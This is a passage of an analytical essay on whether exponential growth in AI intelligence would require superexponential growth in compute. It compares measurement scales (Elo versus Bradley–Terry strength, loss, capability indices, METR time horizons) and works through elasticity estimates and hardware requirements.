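Real test scores seem to roughly follow the power-law case. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 17 billion parameters and measured their accuracy on twelve benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They found that the negative logarithm of accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, falls approximately as a power of training compute. When accuracy is close to 100 percent, its negative logarithm is almost equal to the share of wrong answers, so that share also falls roughly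 as a power of compute. With an exponent of 0.2, the example would require more compute under their formula, about 12,000 times the starting amount for 90 percent and about 1.6 billion times for 99 percent.

Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula on models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit it, and its predictions were off by about two percentage points on average. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but not for establishing what happens between 98 and 100 percent, where the required compute becomes enormous.

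Their main formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible, though they point out that some benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions. Suppose the answer key in the example is wrong for 2 percent of the questions, so a system that always answers correctly scores 98 percent. The exponential target then reaches the ceiling about eleven days earlier. Errors in the answer key would therefore change the date by which hardware must become infinite, which means the date can hardly be a fact about intelligence.

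Item response theory, a method from human testing, supports the same point more generally. It estimates a test-taker's ability separately from the difficulty of each question. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the two and approaches 100 percent as ability increasingly exceeds difficulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, applied the theory to 6,612 checkpoints (versions of language models saved during training) and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They found that estimated ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

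That line has no ceiling, but the share of right answers on any fixed set of questions can't exceed 100%. The line implies that once a model is much better than a question requires, its chance of getting that question wrong shrinks as a power of compute, as in the example. If ability followed the line indefinitely, exponential growth in the ability estimate would need only double-exponential compute. For the same systems' percentage score on the same questions to keep growing exponentially, compute would have to become infinite within a year, because the score would reach 100%. The line may not continue far beyond the models that Truong and colleagues measured.

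This weakens one of Thorstad's replies to critics. He invites anyone who dislikes his performance metrics to supply others that show consistent exponential increases, and adds that no plausible ones have appeared. But a percentage score can't keep growing exponentially, however capable the systems become, because it can't exceed 100 percent. A score of 50 percent can double only once, and a score of 1 percent fewer than seven times. The lack of a percentage score that keeps growing exponentially therefore isn't evidence about intelligence either way.

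Intelligence could still have a ceiling of its own. Ord argues that even an optimal reasoner would need to run experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Progress might also stall much earlier, for example because the training data lack information about some domains. If intelligence has a ceiling on the chosen scale, exponential growth on that scale has to end, however fast hardware grows.

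Harder questions can help distinguish the two cases. If two systems both score 99 percent on an old test but one does far better on a harder test, the old test was too easy to show the difference between them. If they stay level on every harder test that anyone can devise, the ceiling may be real, at least for that kind of problem.

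## Choosing a scale for intelligence

A harder test can show that one system is better than another, but not how many times better. Exponential growth in intelligence would mean that intelligence doubles repeatedly over equal periods of time, so forecasting it requires a scale on which "twice as intelligent" has a meaning.

### Why a ranking isn't enough

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes the standard theory of measurement, in which numbers have to mirror a relation in the world. If one AI system is at least as capable as another, its number has to be at least as high. Many sets of numbers meet this requirement. Suppose a developer releases three systems a year apart, each better than the last. Progress looks linear if we score them 1, 2 and 3, exponential if we score them 1, 2 and 4, and faster than exponential if we score them 1, 10 and 1,000.

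Whether a quantity doubles can also depend on where its scale puts zero. An oven that warms from 10 to 20 to 40 degrees Celsius doubles its reading twice, but in Fahrenheit the readings are 50, 68 and 104. Ratios don't carry over because both are interval scales, which have an arbitrary zero. On a ratio scale, such as metres or kelvins, zero means none of the quantity. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) recommends ratio scales for AI, and notes that ability scores from item response theory form only an interval scale, while IQ scores are percentiles of a normal distribution.

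The zero of an intelligence scale is arbitrary, and moving it adds a constant to every score. This changes how fast compute must grow over the next few years, but not the long-run conclusion of the hardware argument. With a constant added, the elasticity of a logarithmic curve still falls towards zero, and that of a square-root curve still approaches one half. Replacing every score with its logarithm, however, can change the long-run conclusion.

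A true zero isn't enough to determine which scale to use for intelligence either. A chess program's search depth, the number of moves it looks ahead, is a ratio scale with a true zero, but it rises with the logarithm of compute. If a player has ten options at each move, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking eight ahead means examining 100 million.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes a ratio scale for AI with the same property. The scale rates a pattern-finding problem in bits, adding the length of the pattern's description to the logarithm of the time needed to run that description. Each extra bit doubles the work of a general search for the answer, so a 100-bit problem takes about a quadrillion times as much searching as a 50-bit one. The scale is therefore inherently logarithmic in the work of a general search, though trained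 models may find answers more efficiently.

### The evidence from five fields

Thorstad's main evidence for sublinear returns comes from Thompson and colleagues, who collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. In each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so the slope is the gain in performance from a tenfold increase in computing power.

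Their chess data run from a novice-level program in 1957 to a championship program in 2019. The Go analysis starts in 1990 because few earlier programmers recorded their computing power. For weather, they used temperature forecasts by the US government's weather agency. For protein folding, they went through about 200 papers from a prediction contest and found usable computing figures for only five systems. For oil, they studied BP's exploratory offshore wells, after removing a downward trend of 14 percentage points a year that came from the easy oil running out. They had planned to include three other companies, but two had too few data points and they didn't trust the third's data.

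| Field | Observations | Measure of performance | Change per tenfold increase in compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | Average temperature error | −0.33 °F | 94% |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | 18 | Average temperature error | −0.30 °F | 73% |
| Protein folding | 5 | Similarity to the real structure, 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% |
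| Oil exploration | 33 | Share of wells that succeed | +43 percentage points | 85% |

Computing power thus statistically explains 49 to 94 percent of the variation in performance. But programs also improved over the years, so some of the gains attributed to computing power may have come from better software. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields run experiments to check that more computing helps. The weather agency, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Owners also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, which they would probably not have done if the machines made no difference.

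As a stricter check, they compared changes from one observation to the next. The Go slope fell only to 209 points, but the chess slope fell to 93, with a standard error of 55. Among the weather forecasts, only the three-day result remained statistically significant. Computing power probably helped in all five fields, but how much it helped in chess is uncertain. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, independently expected about 200 points per tenfold increase in speed.

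A logarithm doesn't clearly fit the data better than a power law, even on the original scales. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, which fit roughly as well. In Go, the power law explained 63 percent of the variation and the logarithm 49 percent, though the percentages aren't strictly comparable because one is for the rating and the other for its logarithm.

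If we define accuracy as one divided by the error, the power law for weather has an exponent of about 0.036. The agency's computing power grew by 51 percent a year, which should have raised accuracy by about 1.5 percent a year. The three-day error did fall at that pace, from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. On this scale, forecast accuracy grew exponentially for 45 years, with a doubling time of about 47 years. That is too slow to call an explosion, but it happened with only exponential growth in computing power.

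### Chess ratings are logarithms

The Elo system rates players so that the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a game. It rests on a simpler quantity, Bradley–Terry strength. A player's expected share of the points is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a lottery in which each player holds as many tickets as its strength and a single draw decides the game.

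Neumann and Gros (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that an Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength. A player rated 400 points above another is therefore ten times as strong. If ratings rise linearly with the base-10 logarithm of compute, strength rises as a power of compute, and the exponent is the slope divided by 400.

The exponent is 242/400, or 0.605, for chess and 0.615 for Go. Doubling the strength of a chess program therefore takes a little over three times as much compute, whether the program is weak or strong. For strength to grow exponentially, compute only has to grow exponentially, at about 1.65 times the rate.

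The table applies the chess slope to a program that gets more and more compute.

| Increase in compute | Elo points gained | Strength, as a multiple of the start | Expected score against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 242 | 4 | 80% |
| 100-fold | 484 | 16 | 94% |
| 10,000-fold | 968 | 263 | 99.6% |
| 100 million-fold | 1,936 | about 69,000 | 99.999% |

The last three columns describe the same progress. If compute grows exponentially, the rating rises linearly, strength rises exponentially and the expected score levels off just below 100 percent.

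The history of computer chess fits this conversion. Computing power grew by 38 percent a year on average, which should have made programs about 21 percent stronger each year. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, so strength grew by about 24 percent a year and doubled roughly every 3.2 years. Better software may account for the difference.

Chess is therefore a counterexample to Thorstad's inference, which it was supposed to support. Returns are sublinear on the strength scale, because 0.605 is below 1, so his premise is true there. But his conclusion is false, because strength grew exponentially for six decades without superexponential growth in compute. Neil Thompson, who led the 2022 study, also co-wrote *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which describes the 2022 study's chess and Go results as power laws in strength.

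#### Is Elo the natural scale?

A 2018 blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, made an earlier version of the argument from chess. The post calls Elo "the natural measure of chess-playing skill" and concludes that exponential growth in the inputs has brought only linear growth in output. It defines Elo so that a player rated 100 points above another should win 64 percent of the time, wherever the two are on the scale. But strength has the same property, since a player 1.78 times as strong as another also wins 64 percent of the time. The two scales make the same predictions, so game results can't favour either one.

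Ratios are meaningful on the strength scale but not on the Elo scale. Adding 1,000 points to every Elo rating would change no prediction, so it makes no sense to say that one player has twice another's Elo. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) sets perfect play at zero, which makes every weaker player's rating negative, and doubling a rating of −500 gives −1,000, which is worse. Strength has no fixed unit, but multiplying every player's strength by ten leaves the ratios between players unchanged. Strength is therefore the better of the two scales for asking whether chess ability grows exponentially.

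Experiments with controlled amounts of compute support the power law. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and found a gain of 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of roughly 1.3 from those data, and found exponents of 0.55 in their own experiments with the board games Connect Four and Pentago. The exponent for Hex is above 1, so doubling compute in that game more than doubles strength on this scale.

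Jones suggests a possible reason why strength might follow compute so closely. If each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute, and the highest number won, a player with twice the compute would win two thirds of the time, which is close to what happened in Hex. Perhaps each network in effect has a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, and the player that finds the better strategy wins. Jones says this similarity may be a coincidence. But if the idea is right, strength is roughly a measure of how many strategies a player has, which is fairly intuitive.

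Strength, like Elo, assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A will tend to beat C, which isn't true in a game like rock-paper-scissors. The power law also ends when play becomes perfect. Neumann and Gros saw ratings flatten out as their Connect Four programs came within about ten points of a perfect player. Chess presumably has such a limit too, though nobody knows where it is.

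Among the other measures in the 2022 study, a success rate and a similarity score can't go above 100 percent, and a temperature error can't fall below zero. Elo ratings can keep rising for longer, but ratios between them have no meaning. So none of the five measures is a scale on which exponential growth makes sense and can continue, and Thorstad's evidence can't show that such growth requires superexponential growth in hardware.

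### What a change of scale leaves intact

Ord points out that the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly, so the same progress can be exponential on one fairly natural scale and linear on another. It can even show increasing returns on one and diminishing returns on the other. Ord thinks it is unclear whether progress in computer chess is best described as exponential or linear, and suspects that there may be no fact of the matter about which measure of AI is more natural.

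A singularity, in the sense of growth to infinity by a finite date, depends less on the choice of scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Elo and strength are similar. Suppose a program's strength doubled every time the remaining time until some date halved. Its Elo rating would rise by 120 points at each halving, but there would be infinitely many halvings before the date, so the rating would become infinite too.

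Growth can be superexponential on one scale but not on another. If a program's Elo rating rose with the square of time, its strength would grow superexponentially, but the rating itself would grow more slowly than any exponential.

Whether exponential growth in intelligence requires superexponential growth in compute depends on whether intelligence is more like Elo or more like strength. A forecast of infinite intelligence by a given date, however, requires infinite compute by that date on either scale, as long as finite compute yields only a finite score. A critic of a literal singularity can therefore make this hardware objection without choosing a scale.

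The choice of scale does affect how quickly the required compute grows before that date. If strength rises hyperbolically, the chess exponent implies that compute must grow about threefold each time the remaining time halves. If the Elo rating rises hyperbolically instead, the halving that takes it from 1,000 to 2,000 requires more than 10,000 times as much compute, and the next halving, from 2,000 to 4,000, requires a further factor of about 180 million.

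### Thirty-three million times more intelligent

Thorstad's other argument also depends on the scale. He doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, even though the number of transistors on the best chips grew by that factor. If he is right, intelligence did not grow in proportion to the number of transistors, but it could still have grown as a power of that number with an exponent below one.

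Even an exact figure for how much intelligence grew between two dates can't distinguish a power law from a logarithm. If intelligence were the logarithm of the number of transistors, with zero intelligence at one transistor, it would have risen about 3.1-fold over those fifty years. A power law with an exponent of 0.066 gives the same increase. Yet exponential growth in intelligence would require superexponential growth in the number of transistors under the logarithm, and only exponential growth under the power law.

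The intuition also depends on the unit. Suppose computing power grew in step with the transistor count, increasing 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. At the chess slope, that adds about 1,800 Elo points, roughly the gap between a beginner and the world champion. Most people would accept that chess programs improved by that much over the period. On the strength scale, the same improvement is a factor of 35,000. This sounds absurd if we read it as "35,000 times more intelligent", but the factor describes odds, and sounding strange in those words doesn't make it implausible.

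### What the scale has to explain

Thorstad has a better reply. He asks advocates who claim an enormous increase in intelligence to say what they mean by intelligence and to explain how that notion supports their view. For example, they have to explain why more intelligence in that sense should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design AI systems, and why a system several orders of magnitude above the average human should have "impressive and godlike powers".

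Chess strength is clear enough to meet the first demand, but it does badly on the second. Stockfish, the best chess program in the 2022 study, was rated 665 points above the peak of former world champion Magnus Carlsen. That makes it about 46 times as strong, and Carlsen could expect to score about 2 percent against it. If it became a thousand times stronger, his expected score would fall to about 0.002 percent, which would hardly matter because he would already lose nearly every game.

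The forecast, the evidence and the predicted consequences therefore all have to use the same scale. Advocates can't switch to a scale like strength to get exponential growth and then assume it will have the consequences people imagine when they hear "a thousand times more intelligent". Similarly, critics can't measure returns in Elo points and then use the result against a forecast on some other scale.

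A small gain on one scale can be a large gain on another that people care about more. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* gives a hypothetical example in which every doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points, so IQ rises only logarithmically with hardware. But 20 points above the smartest human might be enough to solve problems that thousands of scientists have worked on without success. Discoveries or economic value could then grow much faster with hardware than IQ does. AI Impacts concludes that the important question is how hardware affects "metrics that matter to us".

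The example gives no data, but we can work out what would have to be true for it to answer the hardware argument. Suppose that every 20 IQ points multiplied the rate of discovery by 1.5. Each doubling of hardware, which adds 20 points, would then multiply the rate by 1.5, so the rate would be proportional to hardware to the power 0.585. Exponential growth in the rate of discovery would need only exponential growth in hardware, even though IQ was logarithmic in hardware. The same holds for any factor above 1, though hardware would have to grow very fast if the factor were close to 1.

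The answer could change if extra IQ points helped less than that. For instance, if the rate of discovery grew only with the square of IQ, it would rise as the square of the logarithm of hardware, and exponential growth would again require superexponential growth in hardware. So the reply works if each extra point keeps multiplying the rate of discovery by at least some fixed factor, far beyond the human range. Thorstad's separate argument that good ideas become harder to find is a reason to doubt this. We can't use IQ tests to check, because no one scores that high.

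People can also want different things from the same system. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each interval, so improvement has to stop at 100 percent accuracy. The other wants the agent to handle ever longer tasks at an acceptable error rate, which has no obvious limit. If the chance of error at each step falls as a power of compute, the length of task the agent can complete rises roughly as a power of compute. The second engineer will therefore keep benefiting from growth in compute after the first has stopped seeing much benefit.

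In some contests, such as when a contract goes to the best system, only the ranking matters. A tiny lead may then be very valuable, whether or not the underlying progress is called exponential.

### A checklist for choosing a scale

1. Start with the consequence that the forecast is about, such as scientific discoveries or the design of better AI systems, and choose a quantity that bears on it directly. A game rating is a poor choice unless the forecast is about games.
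2. Find out which changes to the numbers would leave every prediction the same. If one could add 1,000 to every score, as with Elo, "doubling" has no meaning until someone justifies a zero.
3. Check whether the scale has a maximum. If it does, exponential growth has to stop there, and that by itself says nothing about hardware.
4. Convert the scores to closely related scales, such as their logarithm, the odds of success or one divided by the error rate, and work out the elasticity on each. If the verdict on hardware changes, the argument needs a reason for preferring one scale.
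5. Give that reason without appealing to the shape of the curve. Someone who picks Elo because it makes progress look linear, or strength because it makes progress look exponential, has assumed the answer.
6. Try the scale on familiar cases. By Elo's own arithmetic, Carlsen at his peak was about 50,000 times as strong as a beginner rated 1,000. Anyone who forecasts a thousandfold rise on such a scale should expect something less dramatic than the number suggests.
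7. Keep to one scale from the evidence through to the conclusion, or show how to convert between them.

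## Estimating returns to compute in current AI systems

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion now mostly concern language models. Researchers have no agreed scale for measuring these models' intelligence, so they have to estimate the elasticity separately on each candidate scale. Their estimates range from about 0.05 to above 0.6.

### How to estimate an elasticity

1. Find models that share the same software, meaning the same design, training method and data, and differ only in how much compute went into them.
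2. Check that compute varies by several orders of magnitude and that no model scores close to the top or bottom of the scale.
3. Fit at least two curves. Under a power law, the logarithm of the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Under logarithmic returns, the score itself does. A third curve that is free to bend will show whether the elasticity falls as compute grows.
4. Report the elasticity with its margin of error and the range of compute behind it.

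Holding software fixed matters most, because software and compute have improved together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) plots the compute OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025 against the length of software tasks its models could finish. The two grew at nearly the same rate, which would imply an elasticity of task length with respect to compute of about 1. But OpenAI's software also improved over that period. When Whitfill and colleagues compared models with the same software, the elasticity was 0.454.

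Tests with a floor and a ceiling cause a different error. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found that most models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations do little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Above that level, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. If guessing scores 25 percent, accuracy would reach 100 percent after about six such increases. The curve is therefore flat, then steep, then flat again, and the elasticity depends on which part of the curve the models are on.

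A short range of compute makes it hard to distinguish a power law from a logarithm mainly when the exponent is small. Suppose a score grows as compute to the power 0.05. Over a hundredfold range of compute, it rises by 26 percent, and a logarithmic curve drawn through the two endpoints misses the true midpoint by less than 1 percent. Noise in the test scores would easily hide that difference. Over ten orders of magnitude, the error grows to 17 percent. With an exponent of 0.3, the logarithmic curve is off by 25 percent over a hundredfold range, so a decent experiment could rule it out.

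### Scaling laws for language models

The widest-ranging evidence is about loss, a model's error in predicting text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, as long as model size and data grow along with it. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

With that exponent, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Toby Ord emphasized this in a 2025 essay, *The Scaling Paradox*, arguing that the scaling laws that set off the rush to build larger models show very poor returns to scale.

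Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for their 2022 study and fitted a scaling law in which loss never falls below a certain floor, however much compute a developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss above that floor fell with model size and data, with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 respectively. If a developer splits extra compute optimally between the two, these combine into an exponent of about 0.15 for compute (the product of the two exponents divided by their sum). Halving the loss above the floor then takes about 90 times as much compute.

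For the same kind of progress, the elasticity of intelligence with respect to effective compute is 0.05 if intelligence is defined as one divided by the loss, and 0.15 if it is defined as one divided by the loss above the floor. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the first quantity grows by 12 percent a year and the second by about 42 percent, doubling roughly every two years. Neither needs superexponential growth in compute to grow exponentially. Measurements spanning seven orders of magnitude were not enough to settle the shape of the curve, but if the floor is real, Kaplan's law can't hold indefinitely, because one divided by the loss then has a ceiling.

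It is also unclear how either quantity relates to intelligence. Halving a model's excess loss doesn't make it twice as intelligent in any obvious sense, and people who forecast an intelligence explosion care about what models can do.

### Capability indices

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years before the best models approach a perfect score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model scores 50 percent when the two are equal. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they tested, the method can place a 2023 model and a 2025 model on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

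To separate the effect of compute from that of software, Ho and colleagues compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, each trained with a single recipe. They fitted a straight line to capability against the logarithm of training compute. On average, a tenfold increase in compute raised capability by about 0.39 units, with family averages from 0.28 to 0.46. On the same scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to high, scored 2.65. At the average slope, closing that gap with compute alone would take about 500 times as much compute.

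The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. We can use its scores to check whether the line is straight. The calculations in the table are not Epoch's, and they assume that every model in a family was trained on the same amount of data, so compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters.

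| Family | Parameters, in billions | Rise in compute | Index points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 to 13 | 1.9-fold | 7.3 | 27 |
| Llama 2 | 13 to 70 | 5.4-fold | 8.0 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 70 | 8.8-fold | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 to 405 | 5.8-fold | 3.5 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5 to 3 | 6-fold | 20.0 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 to 32 | 10.7-fold | 12.0 | 12 |

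In all three families, the larger models gained less than half as much per tenfold increase as the smaller ones. Logarithmic returns would give the same gain each time, so these returns look worse than logarithmic. However, the scores are rough. Epoch AI gives the smallest Llama 3.1 model a range of 104 to 121, which is wider than the gap between its score and the largest model's. Limited data could also explain the flattening, because data becomes a bottleneck if a developer makes a model fifty times larger but trains it on the same text.

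These capability scales have the same weakness as chess ratings, so a logarithmic relationship between compute and capability supports Thorstad only if taken at face value. Ho and colleagues note that adding a constant to every capability and difficulty would leave the fit unchanged, as would stretching the scale and adjusting the benchmarks' slopes to match. "Twice the capability" therefore has no meaning on these scales. The formula for the index in Epoch AI's *Methodology* implies that a model's odds of success on a benchmark rise exponentially with its capability. If capability is logarithmic in compute, those odds grow as a power of compute. On WinoGrande, the language test that Ho and colleagues used to fix their scale, the exponent is about 0.17.

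#### Reinforcement learning and time to think

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever succeeded. Compute therefore has two new uses, the reinforcement learning itself and the longer reasoning on each question.

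Scores on the index give a rough indication of how much reinforcement learning and extra compute per answer each contribute. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and DeepSeek-R1, made by adding reinforcement learning to the same base model, scores 139.7. At Llama 3.1's average of 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, that 6.6-point gain would take nearly seven times as much ordinary training compute, but the added training used only a small fraction of the original run's compute. The "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models, which use more compute on each answer, show smaller gains over the standard versions: 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. These gains are smaller than the margins of error.

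None of these comparisons gives an elasticity. Going from no reinforcement learning to some is a change of method, so most of R1's gain is better counted as software. Estimating returns requires using the same method with more and more compute. Ord did this in another 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, using charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model. Scores on a mathematics test rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning and for thinking time, but half as steeply for reinforcement learning. A 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised scores about as much as a hundredfold increase in thinking time.

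Those are poor returns, but they are percentages of correct answers over a short range, so we can't tell from them whether the underlying relationship is logarithmic or a power law. Long thinking also complicates the hardware calculation, because it uses compute on every question, whereas training happens once. A forecast that depends on long thinking must therefore include hardware in proportion to how much people use the model.

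### METR's time horizon

Thorstad asked for a measure of consistent exponential growth. The main candidate is the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in 2025, a year after Thorstad's paper.

METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the work takes a person, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, though agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A thousand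 separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks rather than as a single thousand-hour task.

Growth on this measure has been exponential. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR reports that an exponential fits those data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, and about 131 days since 2023. The compute behind these models also grew exponentially, not superexponentially. Unlike a capability index, the horizon has a true zero, so one horizon can meaningfully be called twice as long as another. Thorstad's inference fails on this scale, as it does for chess strength.

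#### The elasticity of the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues took their elasticity estimate of 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training compute spans about four orders of magnitude. At that elasticity, doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much training compute. Most of the horizons are indirect estimates from other benchmarks. The Llama models were tested on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually tests models.

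A second estimate can be calculated from the results of Ho and colleagues, though they don't make it themselves. They found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their measure of capability, by 3.69 per unit. Capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Multiplying the two gives an elasticity of 0.62, or between 0.44 and 0.74 depending on the Llama family. This estimate isn't independent of the first, since both use Llama 3.1 and METR's data. But it does show that whether returns are logarithmic depends on the scale, since the same models have logarithmic returns on the capability scale and power-law returns on the time scale.

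Whitfill and colleagues also argue from theory that the elasticity is constant. They assume that software progress depends on the compute available for experiments, and that better software acts like extra compute. If compute and the horizon have both grown at constant rates for years, their equations then imply a power law. Without those assumptions, a falling elasticity could produce the same history if software progress had been speeding up for some other reason.

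The direct evidence for a constant elasticity is weaker. On logarithmic axes, the points level off towards the top. A single slope explains 91 percent of the variation within the families, or 95 percent after a correction for models trained on too little data for their size. A curve that can bend explains 97 percent. An extra parameter never makes a fit worse, but the bend has large consequences. In the curved version, the elasticity is a negative power of compute, so it tends to zero, and it falls fast enough that the horizon approaches a ceiling. (Whitfill and colleagues don't mention the ceiling, but it follows from their formula.) Exponential growth in the horizon would then require infinite compute by a finite date.

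The thirty data points are compatible with both a power law, which needs only exponential growth in compute, and a bending curve, on which no amount of compute is enough. Whitfill and colleagues regard their evidence as consistent with a power law but not decisive, which seems right. Their forecasts for this decade and the next depend on which curve is used. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projected in 2025, models reach a one-week horizon later than they would if compute kept growing at its earlier pace, by two years under the power law and seven years under the bending curve.

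#### What the horizon leaves out

Some possible errors in the time horizon don't affect the elasticity. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that a systematic error could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the elasticity, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But if METR happened to give the harder tasks to faster people, long tasks are longer than measured, and the estimates of both the growth rate and the elasticity are too low.

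Another doubt concerns the use of time as the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's public data and fits new models, one of which converts a task's length into a difficulty. Doubling a task's length doesn't necessarily add the same amount of difficulty each time. If each doubling adds more difficulty than the last, a horizon that doubles at a steady pace represents growing gains in the ability the tasks require, and if each adds less, the gains are shrinking. Either way, the exponential trend may partly result from measuring progress in time.

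Measurement is also getting harder. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but progress is weaker where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

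These results fit a warning from Ord, who compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures. Ord writes that an infinite horizon would only mean that a system could do the kinds of task in the benchmark, at any length, with perfect reliability. The system might still be less creative than a person, need far more examples to learn something, or be unable to keep learning on the job. Another system could also solve much harder problems with much less compute.

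If the horizon became infinite at some finite amount of compute, its elasticity would rise without limit as compute approached that amount, and the required growth rate of compute would fall towards zero. The hardware argument would then fail completely for this measure, but we would still not know how much compute general intelligence needs.

The time horizon is therefore the kind of measure Thorstad requested, but it does not meet the further demand that the measure support the predicted consequences. The reanalysis of METR's data puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes. On this scale, the three orders of magnitude that advocates ask for would raise it to 67 hours, less than two working weeks for one person. Software that reliably did two weeks of programming would be very valuable, but nobody would call it godlike.

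### Subtracting the contribution of software

The elasticities above say how much effective compute a forecast needs. Better software supplies part of it, which leaves this much for hardware:

Required yearly growth in hardware = required yearly growth in effective compute ÷ yearly gain from software

Effective compute is the amount of hardware compute multiplied by software efficiency, so if effective compute has to grow twelvefold in a year and software becomes three times as efficient, hardware compute has to grow fourfold.

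Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute rises tenfold each year. If intelligence follows a power law in effective compute with an exponent of 0.3, it would double every year, because 10 to the power 0.3 is almost exactly 2. Software accounts for a factor of 3 in the tenfold rise, which leaves a factor of about 3.4 for hardware. Cheaper chips (1.5-fold a year) and higher spending (2.5-fold) together give 3.75, which is enough. On these assumptions, intelligence could double every year for as long as the recent trends last.

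The next table gives the hardware growth needed for the same target at other elasticities. A figure below 1 means the amount of hardware could shrink.

| Elasticity | Software stands still | Software 3 times as efficient each year | Software 6 times as efficient each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 (time horizon, from Ho and colleagues) | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.454 (time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues) | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
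| 0.3 (worked case) | 10 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.154 (one divided by the loss above the floor) | 90 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.05 (one divided by the loss) | 1 million | 350,000 | 175,000 |

Software progress alone could nearly double the time horizon every year, or more than double it. Doubling either loss-based measure every year would require hardware to grow much faster than it has recently, even at the higher rate of software progress.

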